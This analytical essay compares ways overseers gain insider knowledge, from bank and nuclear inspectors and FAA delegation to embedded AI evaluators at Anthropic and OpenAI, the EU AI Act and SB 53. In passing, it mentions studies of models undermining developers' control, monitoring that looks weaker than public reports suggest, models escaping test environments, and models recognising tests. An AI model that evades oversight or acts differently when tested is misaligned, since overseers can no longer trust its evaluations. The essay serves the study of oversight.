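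These rules did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. Inspectors had known about acid deposits, but the Government Accountability Office found that they hadn't understood what the deposits meant, partly because they lacked training. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission.

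The inspectors at Davis-Besse could already go wherever an employee could, but they needed better judgement about what they saw and a company that told them the truth about the rest.

### Engineers who certify their own company's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than the nuclear regulator by authorising some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. In *Trust and Technology*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) argued that it does this because testing an aircraft requires judgements that only people with tacit knowledge of the technology can make well. For example, engine makers fire dead birds into running engines to see whether the engines survive. Specialists disagree about how many birds to use, how heavy they should be and whether dead birds behave like live ones. An official watching the test can't easily tell whether the engine maker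 made the right choices.

The standard for safety also makes direct testing impossible. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion hours of flight. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would have to fly for about three billion hours without such a failure. With a thousand aircraft constantly in the air, that would take

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{1000 \times 8760} \approx 342 \text{ years}$$

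so the FAA has to rely on engineers' calculations and assumptions. Downer concluded that it regulates at a distance, by judging whether the engineers deserve trust because it can't fully judge the aircraft.

That approach failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

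In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of Boeing's authorised engineers also reported perceiving undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Judging people instead of machines works only if those people can safely report bad news and choose to do so.

The FAA's lack of information only partly explains what went wrong. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about four months after the first.

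In his later book *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argued that airliners became so reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from billions of hours of service. AI companies replace their models every few months. If Downer is right, an AI regulator would depend on company engineers' judgement even more than the FAA does, and would have a much shorter record against which to check that judgement.

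### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can watch how the company trains models and how its safeguards work, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged material. It normally withholds the architecture of its models too, because it worries that evaluators, who also work with other companies, could accidentally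 reveal a design.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them, but METR can tell readers what access it had. Other evaluators start with less freedom. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company decides what they see, and they need its approval to publish.

METR had fewer rights over its earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards worked. According to 春夏冬, the private version of the risk report included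 examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring systems had responded. Reading them led the reviewers, who already knew the subject well, to think that some risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested.

For its study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny, and took no payment. The study also had weaker protection than the terms Anthropic announced in October. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information but could not stop METR from disclosing that it had. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing but can't assess it.

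When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off". For now, METR, a small nonprofit, knows more about the pace of research at Anthropic than the MPs on the committee do.

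### Four pilots at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme announced in November appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

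Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks on site, from early December, to study OpenAI's tests of model alignment. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

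Transluce can learn about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where insiders' private information matters most, but it isn't allowed to publish those results. It gives the complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public report covers only released models.

A six-person team from Apollo Research, embedded at OpenAI, has four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

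This rule could keep a careless remark from being published as a finding. But if insiders know things nobody has written down, an evaluator will mostly learn them in conversation, and OpenAI can then decide whether the public learns much of this.

METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes all four choices but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

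### What governments can see

Britain has mostly tried to match the labs' expertise by hiring. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has recruited researchers from leading companies and universities. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a leading lab can pay.

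The institute also tests models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates, and it named the British and American government institutes among the organisations it worked with. Testers can discover what a model does without seeing how the company trained it.

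But the institute is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet provided the early access they had promised the British government the previous November. The companies later gave the institute much more access, but they could still stop. The institute publishes some of its results and keeps others confidential.

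Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and ask for its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to help. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the model's sale. The Commission may publish its findings but has to protect trade secrets. A company can end this oversight only by withdrawing from the European market.

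These powers are less certain for a model that a company never sells, because the Act mainly covers models on the market and exempts some research and development before that point. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A company would have a strong reason to dispute that reading.

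California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to enter a lab and test a model. A company can't choose to stop reporting, but it writes both the assessment and the summary.

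AI Frontiers proposed that the American government also require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal models, and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models earlier in development. The centre already tests models before release, but with companies' consent.

### What each arrangement passes on

Reporting duties can give overseers private information, and early testing gives them experience of using a model. Neither passes on much tacit knowledge. For that, overseers need long contact with the work, or they need to hire people who already have the knowledge. Good judgement depends on who the overseers are, and more access doesn't guarantee it.

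| Arrangement | Private information | Early use | Tacit knowledge | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Extensive, by law | Does not apply | Some, lost through rotation | Own, but deference can weaken it |
| Nuclear inspectors | Extensive, by law | Does not apply | Some, over as long as seven years | Own, but limited by training |
| Delegated aircraft certification | What the manufacturer passes on | Test flights | Mostly stays with the manufacturer | Largely borrowed from the manufacturer |
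| METR at Anthropic | Extensive, with exclusions | Yes | Likely, if the team stays | Own specialists |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Selected | Selected models | Some, in weeks or months | Own specialists |
| UK AI Security Institute | What companies agree to share | Yes, by agreement | Mainly through hiring | Own specialists |
| European Commission | On demand, by law | Uncertain before release | Little without hiring | Own staff and outside experts |
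| SB 53 reports | Summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Mostly the company's |

The AI entries under tacit knowledge are guesses, because nobody has tested what evaluators learn from being inside a lab. METR's study at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, while Collins spent ten years among physicists, though METR's staff started with far more relevant training.

Early access is useful even if tacit knowledge takes longer to acquire. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses faults in the company's procedures and dangers that arise earlier, when staff are already using the model. Apollo says that final testing could not have caught the recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has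 an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work, but its point about timing is sound.

### Closeness, consent and pay

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

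Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the right to publish without approval addresses part of the complaint. But METR still lacks the authority of bank examiners. In 2012 a single federal regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan, and the bank could not remove them. METR has six people at Anthropic, under a contract the company signed voluntarily.

The social ties are harder to address, because few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another. If a regulator excluded everyone with friends at a lab, it would lose many of the people best able to judge the work. A mixed team could help, with some members who know the researchers well and others, perhaps from nuclear safety or auditing, who have no reason to care what the researchers think of them.

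The usual worry about the revolving door is that an official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was stricter. This suggests that banks hired them for their knowledge of the rules rather than as a reward for leniency. It doesn't rule out favours in individual cases, and regulators still lose staff. Since 2004, American law has generally required senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving before they take a job at a bank they recently supervised. OpenAI's rules for assessors also include cooling-off periods.

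Who pays the evaluators also matters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR doesn't accept payment from companies for its risk assessments, though they provide access and free use of their models. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, while saying that a pooled fund or government money would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Losing a lab's favour would hurt a nonprofit that relies on donations less than a contractor that relies on the lab's fees, though the nonprofit would still lose its access.

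Rotation also suits AI less well than nuclear power. A reactor changes little in seven years, so a new inspector can learn much of what the old one knew. An evaluator's knowledge of an AI lab is soon out of date, and a replacement has to start again. It may be better to keep a core team and have people outside the team regularly review its conclusions. After the JPMorgan losses, the bank's other main federal regulator asked a group of experienced foreign supervisors to review its work. The regulator then strengthened its teams of specialists who compare banks, and formalised the rotation of its resident examiners.

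An evaluator who has used internal models at several companies, as METR's staff have, can also compare how the companies handle risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their models' raw reasoning. If one company calls a risk unavoidable, an evaluator who has seen how three others handle it may know that it can be avoided.

Outsiders can review the evaluators only if they can see the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible instead of asking people to trust their overall verdict. Scientists outside the labs could then disagree with the analysis, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, says a careful reader of its investigation into the Hugging Face incident should understand the findings about as well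 as she does. But evaluators can publish only what the company allows, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research showed six weeks later.

### Regulating without insider knowledge

Regulators don't always need to understand a technology as well as the people who build it. They can sometimes set a standard for results and leave the company to work out how to meet it. A city can limit aircraft noise without knowing how to design a quieter engine.

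Crude measurements can even beat the insiders' own models. Large banks make detailed calculations of how risky their assets are, which affect how much capital they need. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis. They found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets, which an outsider could have calculated from a balance sheet in a few minutes, predicted bank failures better than the official risk-adjusted ratio did.

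An AI regulator could similarly limit how often a model helps with a dangerous request, or count how often models break out of their test environments. It would need good tests and honest reports, but not a researcher's intuition about training. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that such standards work best when the regulator can measure the result. If it can't, it may have to require companies to plan for risks and show that they follow their plans, as SB 53 does, though judging whether a plan is good takes more expertise.

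Measured outcomes are also less useful for estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. If a company runs 10,000 independent tests without a catastrophic failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence, which would be far too high for a model that handles millions of tasks a day. Some models also recognise tests, so even a perfect score might be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

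The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that a company often knows more than a regulator about the risks of its work and the cost of reducing them. Making the company pay for the harm it causes gives it a reason to use that knowledge, and the regulator doesn't need to have it. But liability works poorly when the company couldn't afford to pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

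Suppose an AI lab has $500 billion in assets and one of its models could cause $2 trillion of damage. A safety measure costing $1 billion would reduce the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. For society, the expected saving is

$$0.001 \times \$2{,}000 \text{ billion} = \$2 \text{ billion}$$

so the measure is worth buying. But the lab can't lose more than its assets, so it saves only

$$0.001 \times \$500 \text{ billion} = \$0.5 \text{ billion}$$

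and has no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers would then have to estimate the risk, and they are outsiders too.

Liability therefore suits frequent, limited harms better than a catastrophe. For those harms, it can also reveal private information, because courts can order a company to hand over documents that a voluntary evaluator would never see. Investigators obtained many of the internal messages about the 737 MAX by legal demand, but only after the crashes.
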